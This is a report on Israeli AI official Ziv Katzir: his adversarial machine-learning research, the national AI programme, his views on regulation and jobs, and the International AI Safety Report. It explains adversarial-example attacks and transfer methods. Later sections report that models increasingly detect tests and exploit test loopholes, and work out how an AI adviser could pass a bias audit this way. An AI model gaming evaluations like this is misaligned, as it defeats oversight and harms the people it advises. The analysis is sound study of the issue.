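# Ziv Katzir on Israel's national AI programme and the assessment of AI safety

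## Katzir's research on deceiving AI systems and the start of the national programme

Ziv Katzir is an Israeli machine-learning researcher and former technology executive who took charge of the country's first national AI programme in 2021. He ran it from the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds research and development in Israeli industry. While in that post, he became Israel's nominee to the panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the science on AI's capabilities and risks. The programme is officially called the National Program for Artificial Intelligence. This report calls it "the 2021 programme" to distinguish it from the one the government approved in June 2026.

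Katzir came to government after about 15 years at the software company Verint, according to the OECD's biographical page *Ziv Katzir*. His last role there was chief technology officer of the cyber intelligence division, which later became a separate company, Cognyte. He had served in the army as an ordnance officer, not in one of the technology units that are the usual route into Israeli high-tech. He got his first software work thanks to code he had written since high school, Karish-Hazony (2024) reported in the April 2024 interview *The man in charge of AI in Israel predicts professions will disappear*. At forty he took leave to write a doctorate on what happens to AI systems when people try to deceive them. When the Innovation Authority then advertised the programme post, he applied and got it. He called it "the most difficult position that I have had in my entire career". Ben-Gurion University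 awarded the degree in 2022, when he was already in office, for his thesis *Applications and Implications of Adversarial Machine Learning*, supervised by Yuval Elovici.

### Adversarial examples

The thesis concerns a weakness that researchers first documented systematically in 2013. Take a classifier $f$, which assigns a label to an input $x$, say an image. An adversarial example is an altered input $x + \delta$ for which

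$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixels, and $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the size of $\delta$, small enough that a person would not notice the changes or would still give the image the same label. One common measure of that size is the largest change to any single pixel.

A toy classifier shows how small changes to many pixels can change a classifier's output. It takes a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the products, and outputs "3" if the sum is positive and "8" if it is negative. Suppose an image of a 3 scores +1, and an attacker who knows the weights shifts every pixel by 0.03, about eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the rest. (Assume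 that no pixel is so close to black or white that the shift runs off the scale.) Each pixel lowers the sum by only 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, but all 784 together lower it by 1.176, so the score falls to −0.176 and the output becomes "8". If the image had only 16 pixels and the same starting score, the shift would lower the score by 0.024 and the output would still be "3".

Real networks are more complex than this, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with proposing in 2014 that networks behave roughly linearly when inputs have very many dimensions, and that this is a main cause of the problem. The toy attack is their "fast gradient sign method", which moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error.

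### Catching an altered image inside the network

The dblp bibliography page *Ziv Katzir* lists seven works on attacks of this kind or on resistance to them that Katzir wrote with Elovici or other colleagues between 2018 and 2022, not counting duplicate preprints. One of the earliest, *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (Katzir and Elovici, 2018), proposes a defence. It starts from the observation that an altered image must resemble its original, say a cat, but be classified by the network as something else, say an aeroplane. Its activation values (the numbers each layer computes) should therefore be close to those of ordinary cat images in the network's early layers and to those of aeroplane images in the last layers. The change from one class to the other must happen somewhere in between, and ordinary images seldom change class in the late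 layers.

To turn this into a detector, they passed ordinary images through a trained network and recorded the activations at every layer, compressed to at most 100 dimensions. At each layer, they gave each image the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. They then estimated how often the label changes between each layer and the next. A new image's score is the sum of one term for each pair of consecutive layers. If the label changes, the term is the logarithm of the usual frequency of change, and if it doesn't, the term is the logarithm of one minus that frequency. For instance, if labels change between two late layers in 1% of ordinary images, a change there adds about −4.6 to the score and no change adds about −0.01. The detector marks an image as adversarial if its score falls below a cutoff.

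Katzir and Elovici tried this on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures in ten classes). They used the Carlini and Wagner attack, then the strongest known, which fooled the classifiers every time without the detector. They measured the detector's success by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. The figure of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 in the abstract excludes images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Such images also change label late, and they made up some 30–40% of the false alarms.

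A bigger reservation is that the attack in these tests targeted only the classifier, whereas an opponent who knows about the detector can try to fool both at once. Katzir and Elovici used nearest-neighbour labelling to make this harder, because it has no gradient (the slope that most attacks follow). They acknowledged that hiding the gradient is necessary for a defence but not sufficient. Carlini and Wagner had broken ten earlier detectors the year before, so a result of 0.92 against an attacker unaware of the detector is weak evidence that it would withstand one determined to evade it.

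### Can an attacker know in advance?

Unlike the toy attacker above, attackers of real systems usually do not know the model's weights. The standard workaround is to train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and use them on the real target. An example that fools both models is said to transfer. Earlier studies had found that around 30–70% of examples transfer, and many researchers concluded that any deployed system was at risk.

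In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) thought this fear was exaggerated. Someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system has one attempt, and an 80% chance of success still leaves a one-in-five chance of arrest. Such an attacker needs to know whether a particular image will fool a particular model, and Katzir and Elovici set out to show that nobody can know this without seeing inside the target model.

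They first assumed an attacker who knows nearly everything about the target. They trained one substitute network on MNIST, and then 100 target networks with the same design and training data, differing only in the random numbers used to start training. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, and only 2% gave the same wrong label as the substitute. With CIFAR-10 and larger networks, the figures rose to 36% and 23%. Examples that fooled every target were extremely rare in both cases.

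They then varied the substitute. Two CIFAR-10 substitutes, again differing only in their random start, led to the same outcome in about 80% of cases, mostly because the examples from both had failed. Among examples that fooled at least one target, agreement dropped to 27%, or 14% when the wrong label also had to match. This way of counting is harsher because it excludes the most common kind of agreement. In a last experiment, the targets were random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. The MNIST examples fooled 74% of these targets on average, but an example's success against the neural networks only weakly predicted its success against the forests, with a correlation of 0.24.

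Katzir and Elovici concluded that prediction is "practically impossible" and that transferability "is not much of a threat to real-world systems". The first claim has held up better than the second. Their attack method produces images just across the substitute's decision boundary, which probably helps explain why so few transferred between the MNIST networks. The 74% rate for random forests would be enough for an attacker who can tolerate failures, such as a spammer. On MNIST, transfer rates also varied far less among the 100 versions of one image (a standard deviation of 0.02) than across all images (0.18), which suggests that a careful attacker could improve the odds by choosing images that transfer more often.

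Elovici followed this up with other colleagues in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022). In their method, the attacker trains several extra substitutes, counts how many of them each example fools, and uses only the top-ranked examples. This raised success from about 20%, the rate for random choice, to near the highest level possible, and to 100% in some scenarios. Katzir and Elovici had written that an attacker could not predict transfer from a laboratory set-up of substitutes, but this method does so well enough to be dangerous. Levy and colleagues agree that the attacker cannot be certain of success, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still describes the lack of any guarantee as an important disadvantage of transfer attacks.

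*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers hardened against attack. On CIFAR-10, the most robust one labels 93.6% of untouched images correctly but only 75.3% under attack, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on untouched images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the hardened models averaged 73.1% on untouched images and 46.7% under attack.

### How the 2021 programme came about

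When Katzir took up his post, the state had already commissioned two large plans for AI and adopted neither in full. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of national preparedness, traces the first to May 2018, when the National Security Council, on the prime minister's instructions, appointed Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania to lead a "National Initiative". Hundreds of experts volunteered on it for about two years. The resulting report, published in September 2020, proposed spending 10 billion new Israeli shekels, but no authorised government forum ever discussed it.

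The plan that did lead somewhere came from Telem, the forum in which Israel's public funders of research pool money for infrastructure too large for any one of them. Telem is a voluntary framework with five founding partners in the programme:

- the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Finance
- the Directorate of Defense Research and Development
- the Planning and Budgeting Committee, which funds the universities
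- the Israel Innovation Authority

The National Digital Agency joined later, and the ministries of justice and foreign affairs took on some of the tasks. In February 2020 Telem's chairman appointed a committee under Orna Berry. The committee found too few AI researchers, too little computing power and poor access to data, and that December it asked for NIS 5.26 billion over five years.

The government gave it about a fifth of that. Government Resolution 212 of 1 August 2021 started a first phase with about NIS 550 million for 2021–2023, and Resolution 173 of 24 February 2023 provided up to NIS 500 million for a second. Official statements describe the two phases together as "one billion shekels over six years". In July 2022, the then innovation minister launched another plan under the same name, the "National Program for Artificial Intelligence", but it stalled after the change of government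 and is not the programme that Katzir ran.

### Objectives and powers

By April 2025 the 2021 programme had grown well beyond research infrastructure. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out five objectives and assigns each task to a body:

| Objective | Main tasks | Responsible bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and research | Computing power, data, Hebrew and Arabic language tools, research grants, a national research institute | Telem; three of its members for the most ambitious research projects |
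| AI in high-tech | Retraining science graduates, attracting experts from abroad, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) | Telem |
| AI in the public sector | Policy on safe AI, guidance, staff training, tools for ministries and municipalities | Innovation and justice ministries, National Digital Agency, interior ministry, Federation of Local Authorities |
| Israel's position abroad | Research partnerships, influence on international rules | Innovation and foreign ministries, Innovation Authority |
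| Preparing the country | Schools, public literacy, workers whose jobs are at risk | Innovation, education and labour ministries |

The table also shows the limits of Katzir's authority as head of the programme. He managed the AI infrastructure work at Telem, and by April 2024 the programme had supported more than fifty projects on Hebrew and Arabic language processing. Ministries and regulators remained responsible for school curricula, state retraining of workers and the rules for AI firms. Even within Telem, members signed their own contracts, and the defence research directorate ordered a NIS 37 million language model in December 2023. In *Ziv Katzir*, a first-person article for the news site Israel21c, he described his role as connecting the various bodies and aligning their work. The State Comptroller found that no government body had overall responsibility for leading a national programme,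 pooling its budgets and supervising the work.

Katzir's account of the difficulty is close to the auditor's. Asked in the April 2024 interview whether he had to fight for money, he said there was a considerable budget. "The key difficulty is in coordinating all the entities", he said, and getting them to move together. He added that this is easier for a small country with a small government than for the United States. The spending record supports him, at least for the money already approved. By the end of 2023 the partners had committed only about NIS 220 million of the first phase's 550 million, or 40%. CTech reported that Telem disputed the Comptroller's conclusions and said they did not accurately reflect the progress made. The underspending also does not show that the budget was big enough, since the Berry committee had asked for five times as much.

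The programme does not cover military AI. Its document leaves defence preparations to "the responsible entities", although the defence research directorate is part of Telem and one of the programme's tasks is to increase the number of AI experts in defence organisations.

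## Katzir's public views on AI risk, jobs and regulation

Katzir gave his views on AI risk in three press appearances, two of them undated. ISRAEL21c's *AI is humanity's best hope and worst fear, says top AI policymaker* covers his talk at Tel Aviv University on 5 February 2024, so it probably appeared that month or soon after. Karish-Hazony published her interview on 1 April 2024. The third is a podcast by the broadcaster ILTV, summarised in Ynetnews' *AI is changing fast*, which places his move to government "about three years" earlier. In April 2024 he had been in the post for two and a half years, so the podcast dates from late 2024 or early 2025.

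### "Technology is always neutral"

In February 2024 Katzir told ISRAEL21c that technology is always neutral and that people make it good or bad. He estimated that 70–80% of the bits carried by the internet have to do with pornography, trafficking and the like, yet asked whether anyone could imagine life without it. He gave no source for the estimate, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If an internet used mostly for bad purposes is still worth having, counting bad uses cannot show that a technology is bad. He made the same argument in April, when he said that good and bad "lie firmly in our own hands", and on the podcast, where he said that societies "typically choose the right way".

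Katzir did not expect machines to take over the world. He told Karish-Hazony that this was a primal fear, although he expected leaps like ChatGPT to keep coming, faster than before. In February he had said that artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and do whatever people can, would probably arrive in our lifetime but was "still far away". He gave no technical reason for ruling out a takeover, arguing only that past technologies had not destroyed the world. That is weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to make the argument if one had, and because a printing press or a steam engine does not plan its own actions. The Israel Innovation Authority was less reserved about the technology in its April 2025 programme document, which described generative AI as a significant stage on the way to general intelligence and forecast AI agents that act in the physical and digital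 world much as people do.

The neutrality argument is a good answer to anyone who condemns AI because criminals use it. The same model can write a phishing email or a letter to the tax office, and a state can punish the phishing without banning the model. But the argument depends on the system doing what its user wants, and two examples from Katzir's own work show that it may not. An image classifier can label a cat as an aeroplane because someone has altered the picture. Katzir also told ISRAEL21c that a career adviser that learns from past employment will steer women away from high-tech, though nobody intended it. An agent that pursues a goal its user never gave it would be a more serious case of the same kind. Whether that can happen depends on how developers train such systems and how well they can check the result, neither of which the neutrality argument addresses.

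Katzir's best reply would be that "our own hands" include those of developers and regulators. A bridge that collapses has no bad intent, but its engineers could have tested it. Likewise, a biased or disobedient system would be the result of human choices. This fits his advice that ministries survey a system's risks before using it. The reply would let him keep the word "neutral", but it assumes that people can find and correct the fault in time, which those who worry about a takeover doubt.

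### Testing a career adviser for bias

The dangers he named in April 2024 were loss of privacy, recommendations that people cannot examine critically, and bias. He illustrated bias with the example of an AI career adviser. If the system learned from twenty years of Israeli employment records, in which most teachers are women and 66% of high-tech workers are men, it would repeat that pattern. He thought this would be worse than prejudice in a human adviser because a computer can make a thousand decisions a second where a person makes one an hour, and because people tend to accept what a computer recommends.

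Deference matters more than speed. If human advisers and the system both misdirect one woman in ten, speed increases the number misdirected but not the share. Deference raises the share who end up in the wrong job, because people who would have argued with a human adviser go along with the machine. Their jobs then enter the records used to train the next version.

Katzir proposed that before launch, testers submit each CV once as a man's and once as a woman's to see whether the recommendation changes. Six months after launch, they would statistically analyse a few thousand real recommendations.

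In an example with invented numbers, testers submit 1,000 CVs, each in a male and a female version. The system recommends high-tech to both versions of 300 CVs, to neither version of 550, only to the man for 120 and only to the woman for 30. If sex made no difference except by chance, the 150 mismatches would split about 75 to 75, with a standard deviation of about 6. A split of 120 to 30 is more than seven standard deviations away, so the system is treating women differently. An even split would also be a bad sign, since 150 people would still have received different advice because of their sex.

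Now suppose the developers remove sex from the data and the system passes the first check perfectly. Six months later, testers look at 5,000 real users (again invented):

| | Men | Women | Share advised to enter high-tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical degree | 1,500 | 1,000 | 60% |
| No technical degree | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10% |
| Advised to enter high-tech | 1,000 (40%) | 750 (30%) | |

The gap of ten percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. Yet the system treats men and women with the same qualifications alike, and the whole gap comes from differences in who holds a technical degree. No one can tell from the statistics whether the system is giving sound advice or repeating the old pattern, so someone has to make that judgement. Katzir accepted this and said he did not want to remove every bias, since sending men for uterine cancer scans in the name of equality would waste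 public money.

The checks would miss bias based on other clues to a person's sex, such as a gap for childcare or the kind of military service. Changing the stated sex leaves those clues in place, so a system that penalises the gap will penalise both versions of the CV equally. In Hebrew, testers would also have to rewrite verbs and job titles, which have masculine and feminine forms. The checks could miss bias in small groups too, because among 100 men and 100 women from one community, the same ten-point gap would be only about one and a half standard errors, too little to tell from chance. They don't look for CVs deliberately altered to fool the system, the subject of Katzir's doctorate. At the speed he described, a biased adviser could reach everyone in the country in six months.

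### One law or many regulators

Katzir wanted the burden of regulation to match the risk. He told Karish-Hazony that nobody suffers material damage if Spotify picks the wrong song, whereas a biased reading of a biopsy is dangerous. He thought most countries agreed on this but disagreed about who should write the rules. The European Union has one law for AI in every field, which sorts uses into forbidden, high-risk and low-risk. Israel prefers sectoral regulation, in which the health regulator deals with AI in health and the financial regulator with AI in finance. He said the United States, Canada and Britain also preferred this approach.

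He argued for it using the example of a drug that might make the patient deaf. Regulators would be unlikely to approve the drug for a fungal nail infection, but if it treated an incurable cancer, he would probably try it himself. A rule based on the side effect alone would get one of these cases wrong, and only someone who knows the field can weigh the harm against the benefit.

This is a good argument for judging each use in its context, but a weaker one against a single law. One medicines law can cover both drugs, and one agency can weigh deafness against the disease. The EU's risk levels are a crude attempt to do the same. The example also assumes that every product belongs to one field. A general-purpose model may be used in a diagnostic tool, a loan decision and a maths tutor. Three regulators can each examine their own product, but none is responsible for the model. The EU law places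 special requirements on such models, as the Israel Innovation Authority noted in April 2025. Israel relies instead on coordination, through a knowledge centre that the innovation ministry set up in early 2024 and a planned forum of regulators. The Authority wrote that the centre still needed more staff with the right expertise.

Katzir also doubted that AI needed new primary legislation. He said there is "no legal vacuum", because impersonating someone to sell their house is already a crime, whatever tool the impostor uses. This holds for existing crimes committed by new means but is less clear for unintended harm, and the programme document itself lists uncertainty about who is responsible when a system fails. The government's 2023 policy paper is also more tentative than he was, advising against general regulation "at this time".

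### Risks and sandboxes in the programme document

Chapter 8 of the Israel Innovation Authority's document, on AI in the public sector, has the programme's main list of risks:

- biased algorithms
- weaknesses that attackers can exploit
- systems that nobody can explain
- deepfakes, disinformation and fraud, with the damage they do to democracy and privacy
- violations of intellectual property
- unclear responsibility for failures
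- danger to the safety of users and others

The list includes all of Katzir's own worries and goes further than he did in the interviews. But neither chapter 8 nor chapter 4, which compares regulation across countries, mentions loss of control (AI systems acting outside anyone's control) or dangerous capabilities such as help with making biological weapons. The nearest phrases are "human oversight" and "human control". The second is one of the legal issues a ministry must analyse when it applies for project money. Chapter 4 also repeats the OECD's principle that systems should work safely even under misuse or in unforeseen conditions.

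A country that only uses the largest AI models is still exposed to these risks, though there is a case for leaving them out of the document. It treats building such models as a business for countries with far more capital, and defence is outside its scope. Both ISRAEL21c and Ynetnews mention fears that AI could help someone create new diseases or toxins, although neither attributes the fear to Katzir. The two chapters contain a good deal about how a ministry should buy and supervise a system, but nothing about what to do if the underlying model is itself dangerous.

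The document's method for finding out about risks in practice is the regulatory sandbox. The procedure has six steps:

1. Officials choose a regulated field where companies are active, rules or other barriers hold them back, and the financial potential is large.
2. They check that potential and look for an Israeli advantage.
3. They narrow the field to one problem, such as trials of driverless public transport, and work out which rules they can relax without endangering the public.
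4. They bring in the regulators, the companies and a directorate within the responsible ministry.
5. The companies run experiments of increasing difficulty over about two years.
6. Throughout, the companies improve their product while the regulator compares the actual risks and benefits with the predicted ones and tries out ways of managing the risks.

The Authority describes the EU's sandboxes as a place to test and certify mature products just before they go on sale. Israel's sandboxes admit technology at an early stage of research, so that the regulator has evidence before writing any rules. However, a prototype may behave differently from the product that follows it. The selection in step 1 is also based on commercial promise, so a dangerous use with little money in it would never enter a sandbox. The target was only one or two sandboxes by 2026, and a two-year trial that began that year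 would report in 2028.

### Jobs

Katzir's forecast for employment hardly changed over the three appearances. In February 2024 he said fears of an unemployment crisis were fading and that every major technological revolution had raised employment. In April he expected some professions to disappear and others to appear, with no mass unemployment. He added that there would always be a "desert generation" of people who find it hard to adjust to new technology, and that "we simply need to help them". On the podcast he said most professionals would need retraining but machines would never replace people.

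His best example was pathology, which has a severe shortage of staff. AI might multiply the number of biopsies a laboratory can analyse by ten or a hundred, with humans reading only the difficult ones. As a hypothetical example, say a laboratory's pathologists read 100 samples a day and AI then takes over 90% of cases. The pathologists still read 100 if the laboratory now receives 1,000 samples a day, but only 30 if it receives 300. The forecast therefore depends on demand growing enough to offset the work AI takes over, which is plausible where patients are waiting and less so elsewhere. The appeal to past revolutions has a similar gap, because people then moved into occupations that machines could not do, and Katzir himself expects machines to do things that people thought they never would.

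Karish-Hazony asked him about a darker view, of a society in which a few people generate most of the value and many are not needed. She attributed this view to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Katzir answered that technology is neutral and compared AI to the internet. He agreed that AI would hurt some groups and that society had a duty to help them, but he did not say what would stop the gains from going to a few people, which could happen even with full employment.

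In June 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported, without giving a source or method, that one million workers, "possibly up to four million", would probably need retraining. The figure includes people who retrain partly to keep their current jobs, so it is not a forecast that four million people will change jobs. The workforce was 4,469,000 in May, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli unemployment rose in May, Central Bureau of Statistics survey reveals*, so the upper figure would cover nearly everyone, which is close to what Katzir said on the podcast. The lower figure has some independent support. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Israel’s Labor Market*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, Emeksiz (2026) put 23% of workers, or about a million people, in occupations where AI can do much of the work and is less likely to complement the worker. Another 44% are highly exposed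 but likely to benefit. These percentages are based on ratings of occupations and do not predict how many people will lose their jobs.

So far there is no mass unemployment, and the rate was 2.8% in May 2026. In September Israelis held 4.11 million jobs, 0.6% more than a year earlier, but high-tech jobs fell by 0.9% to 392,000, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ЦСБ* (2026), a report on official statistics. The strain is clearest among programmers and related professions. The Employment Service counted 95 vacancies per 100 jobseekers in September, down from 135 three years before, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Служба занятости* (2026). Experienced programmers are affected as well as beginners, and 52% of the programmers looking for work have at least five years' experience, up from 44% in 2019.

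It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Researchers at the Taub Center, an Israeli social policy institute, attributed 12–20% of the rise in unemployment among software developers between 2022 and 2024–2025 to AI, with juniors hit hardest. The rest had other causes, including a general slowdown in high-tech. But their data end in 2025, and programmers' prospects worsened during 2026.

Katzir's forecast has therefore held for the country as a whole, but the promised help for those who cannot adjust has started small. NEWSru.co.il's *Управление инноваций и Служба занятости вложат 10 млн шекелей в подготовку специалистов* (2026) reports that the Innovation Authority and the Employment Service announced NIS 10 million in November 2026 to retrain just over 1,000 people for AI-related jobs. At that rate, a little under NIS 10,000 per person, retraining a million workers would cost nearly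 NIS 10 billion, almost ten times the six-year budget of the 2021 programme.

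## The Council of Europe treaty and the International AI Safety Report

Katzir had just returned from negotiating the first international treaty on AI when he gave his April 2024 interview. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, was drafting a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Israel and ten other non-European states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part as observers.

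Katzir told Karish-Hazony that he had spent two years in the talks, that Israel was "a dominant player", and that whole paragraphs of the text came from its work. He gave the example of a "right to innovation", which he called an extremely Israeli position. He accepted that a state must protect its citizens, but argued that if it provides no sandboxes or other places to experiment, the benefits of AI will never arrive. He said the harms might not arrive either, though nobody could guarantee that.

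### What became of the "right to innovation"

The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) adopted about six weeks after the interview, contains no such right. Under its article on the subject, Article 13 ("Safe innovation"), each state "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" controlled environments in which developers can build, try out and test AI systems under official supervision. The stated aim is to foster innovation "while avoiding adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

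That is much weaker than a right. In most of the neighbouring articles, such as those on privacy and equality, each state "shall adopt or maintain" measures. Under Article 13, a state that never opens a sandbox can say it didn't find one appropriate. A company that is refused a place has no claim either, because the treaty's remedies are for violations of human rights. The Council of Europe (2024) also states in the explanatory report that the convention is not intended to create new human rights, and mentions sandboxes as only one way to meet Article 13. Regulators could instead issue special guidance, or letters promising not to take action against a particular product.

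In the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December, Article 13 still had rival proposals in square brackets. In one version states would "provide for" controlled environments, and in another they would "enable, as appropriate, the establishment of" them. The negotiators chose the second, weaker wording. They combined the proposals on what the environments are for, so the final article covers development and experimentation as well as testing.

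Katzir's claim is therefore plausible for the article but overstated for the "right". The draft does not attribute the rival wordings to delegations, so his account is the only evidence that Israel wrote any of them. The general idea was not Israel's alone, since the Council of Europe's ministers had instructed the drafters before the talks began to produce a convention "conducive to innovation". The explanatory report does contain an argument close to his, that failing to make room for responsible innovation leaves the field to more reckless developers.

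A provision in Article 1 probably matters more to Israel. It lets states use either general measures or measures specific to a field, graded by how severe and probable the harm is. The explanatory report adds that they may rely on existing laws and administrative measures. A country can therefore join the treaty and keep regulating AI sector by sector, as Katzir wanted, while the EU applies the same treaty through its single AI law. By December 2023, the wording already appeared without the brackets that mark unsettled text in a treaty draft. By Katzir's account, the United States, Canada and Britain also preferred the sectoral approach, so Israel was asking for it alongside powerful countries.

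### Signed but not ratified

Israel signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Israel Innovation Authority wrote in April 2025 that the innovation ministry had led the work, with a steering committee on which the Authority was one of four supporting bodies. Only seven of the Council of Europe's 46 members signed at the same ceremony, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database, although the Authority wrote that all of them did.

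By October 2026 Israel had still not ratified the treaty, so it is not bound by it. The treaty does not yet bind anyone else either, because it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. So far only the EU, which is not a member, has ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine to take other measures. Israel has not yet announced which it would choose if it ratified the treaty. Ratification would also require Israel to name a body to oversee compliance, report on its progress within two years, and assess whether any uses of AI need a ban. The December 2023 draft went further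 on bans and would have required states to set up mechanisms for imposing them.

The treaty offers little protection against the dangers of the most advanced models. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty might therefore not cover a laboratory that lost control of a model before release. The International AI Safety Report, the other international project Katzir took part in, is mainly about such dangers.

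### How the panel works

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UK government published the rules for its first edition on 1 February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Each country that attended the summit nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel, as do a few international bodies. The Chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope, content and wording.

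A panel member who thinks that a draft exaggerates, for example, the danger of AI systems escaping human control can say so at a panel meeting. The panel must meet at least twice for each report. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The Chair tries to bring the members to agreement, and decides if they can't agree. The panel then sees a near-final version, and a member who still disagrees can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

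A government can therefore influence the report through its nominee but cannot block a finding. In a press release of the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government compared the guiding principles to those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The resemblance is limited, because governments approve the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line.

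The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, updated on 4 July 2025, also says that panel members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This is slightly at odds with the 2026 edition, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. The writers had full discretion and used the reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate.

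### Katzir's seat

Katzir was on the panel for both the interim and full versions of the first edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version published in May 2024, lists him as Israel's member. A bibliographic record by the Social Science Research Council (2025) lists him as an author of the full version of January 2025. This overstates his role, since under the rules panel members comment on the text and others write it.

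Katzir's part in the 2026 edition is uncertain. He was still Israel's nominee in July 2025, when planning for that edition was ending, and Israel is among the 29 countries that nominated a member. But the edition lists the countries without naming their nominees, and the panel changed after July. Australia's seat was vacant then, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page, updated in June 2026, names Liming Zhu as its representative. The United States had a nominee in July but is missing from the 2026 list. It is also unclear whether Katzir still holds Israel's seat. In August 2026 the Innovation Authority put Assaf Horowitz in charge of its AI activities, which makes a change of nominee more likely.

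Katzir is not known to have published any comment on the report or recorded any dissent from it. His silence is weak evidence of agreement, because members send their comments to the secretariat, formal objections are optional, and a member who found a passage doubtful but tolerable would have had little reason to file one.

There is also little sign that the Innovation Authority promoted the findings. Its programme document appeared three months after the report's January 2025 edition, but the chapter on international AI policy does not mention the report. This may be because the chapter is about regulation and the report makes no policy recommendations.

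### The findings and Katzir's own views

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. It reported broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause this, but experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought the stakes high enough to deserve attention. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but they saw improvement in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

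Some experts share Katzir's belief that machines will not take over the world. But he held it with more confidence than the evidence in either edition supports, and he explained the opposing view as a primal fear, whereas the report treats it as a position in a scientific dispute. He made both of his dated statements, in February and April 2024, before the interim version came out, so they cannot be a verdict on the report, and he may have changed his mind since.

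On autonomy, the February 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluation group METR, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a looser standard than "reliably", so the two figures do not show a fiftyfold gain. METR also found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

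The edition's example from mathematics is also out of date. It was gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found the proof with its model Claude.

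Katzir is closer to the report on jobs. The 2025 edition said that many people could lose their current jobs, but that many economists expected new jobs and growing demand elsewhere to offset some or all of the losses. The 2026 edition found no effect on total employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing. Katzir's forecast that professions will disappear without mass unemployment is on the optimistic side of that debate, and his later remark that machines would never replace people goes beyond it.

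The findings on testing bear most directly on Katzir's proposals. The International AI Safety Report's main criticism in January 2025 was that safety tests are spot checks, which can miss dangers because they cover a limited set of situations that differ from real use. The 2026 edition describes a more troubling problem. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

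Katzir's first check for a biased career adviser, submitting each CV once as a man's and once as a woman's, is vulnerable to this problem if the adviser runs on a modern language model. In the earlier invented example, the adviser recommended high-tech only to the man for 120 of 1,000 CVs and only to the woman for 30. If the model recognised 95% of the pairs as a test and gave both versions the same answer, those numbers would fall to about 6 and 2. A fair system could easily produce that difference by chance, so the testers would pass a system that still discriminates against real users. His second check, on real recommendations six months after launch, is harder to defeat because the data come from ordinary use. It comes too late for people who have already had bad advice, but the newer findings make it the more important of the two.

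The report's 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, two of the dangers Katzir named in 2024. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left both out. They kept a third danger he had named, that people accept a computer's advice too readily, in a section on human autonomy. Katzir had said nothing new, so the report overlapped less with his public remarks in 2026 than in 2025.

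### Israel's other links to AI safety work

Katzir had a second international advisory role, as a government member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which considers the possible long-term benefits and risks of AI. The OECD's biographical page lists his membership but doesn't give its dates or describe what he contributed.

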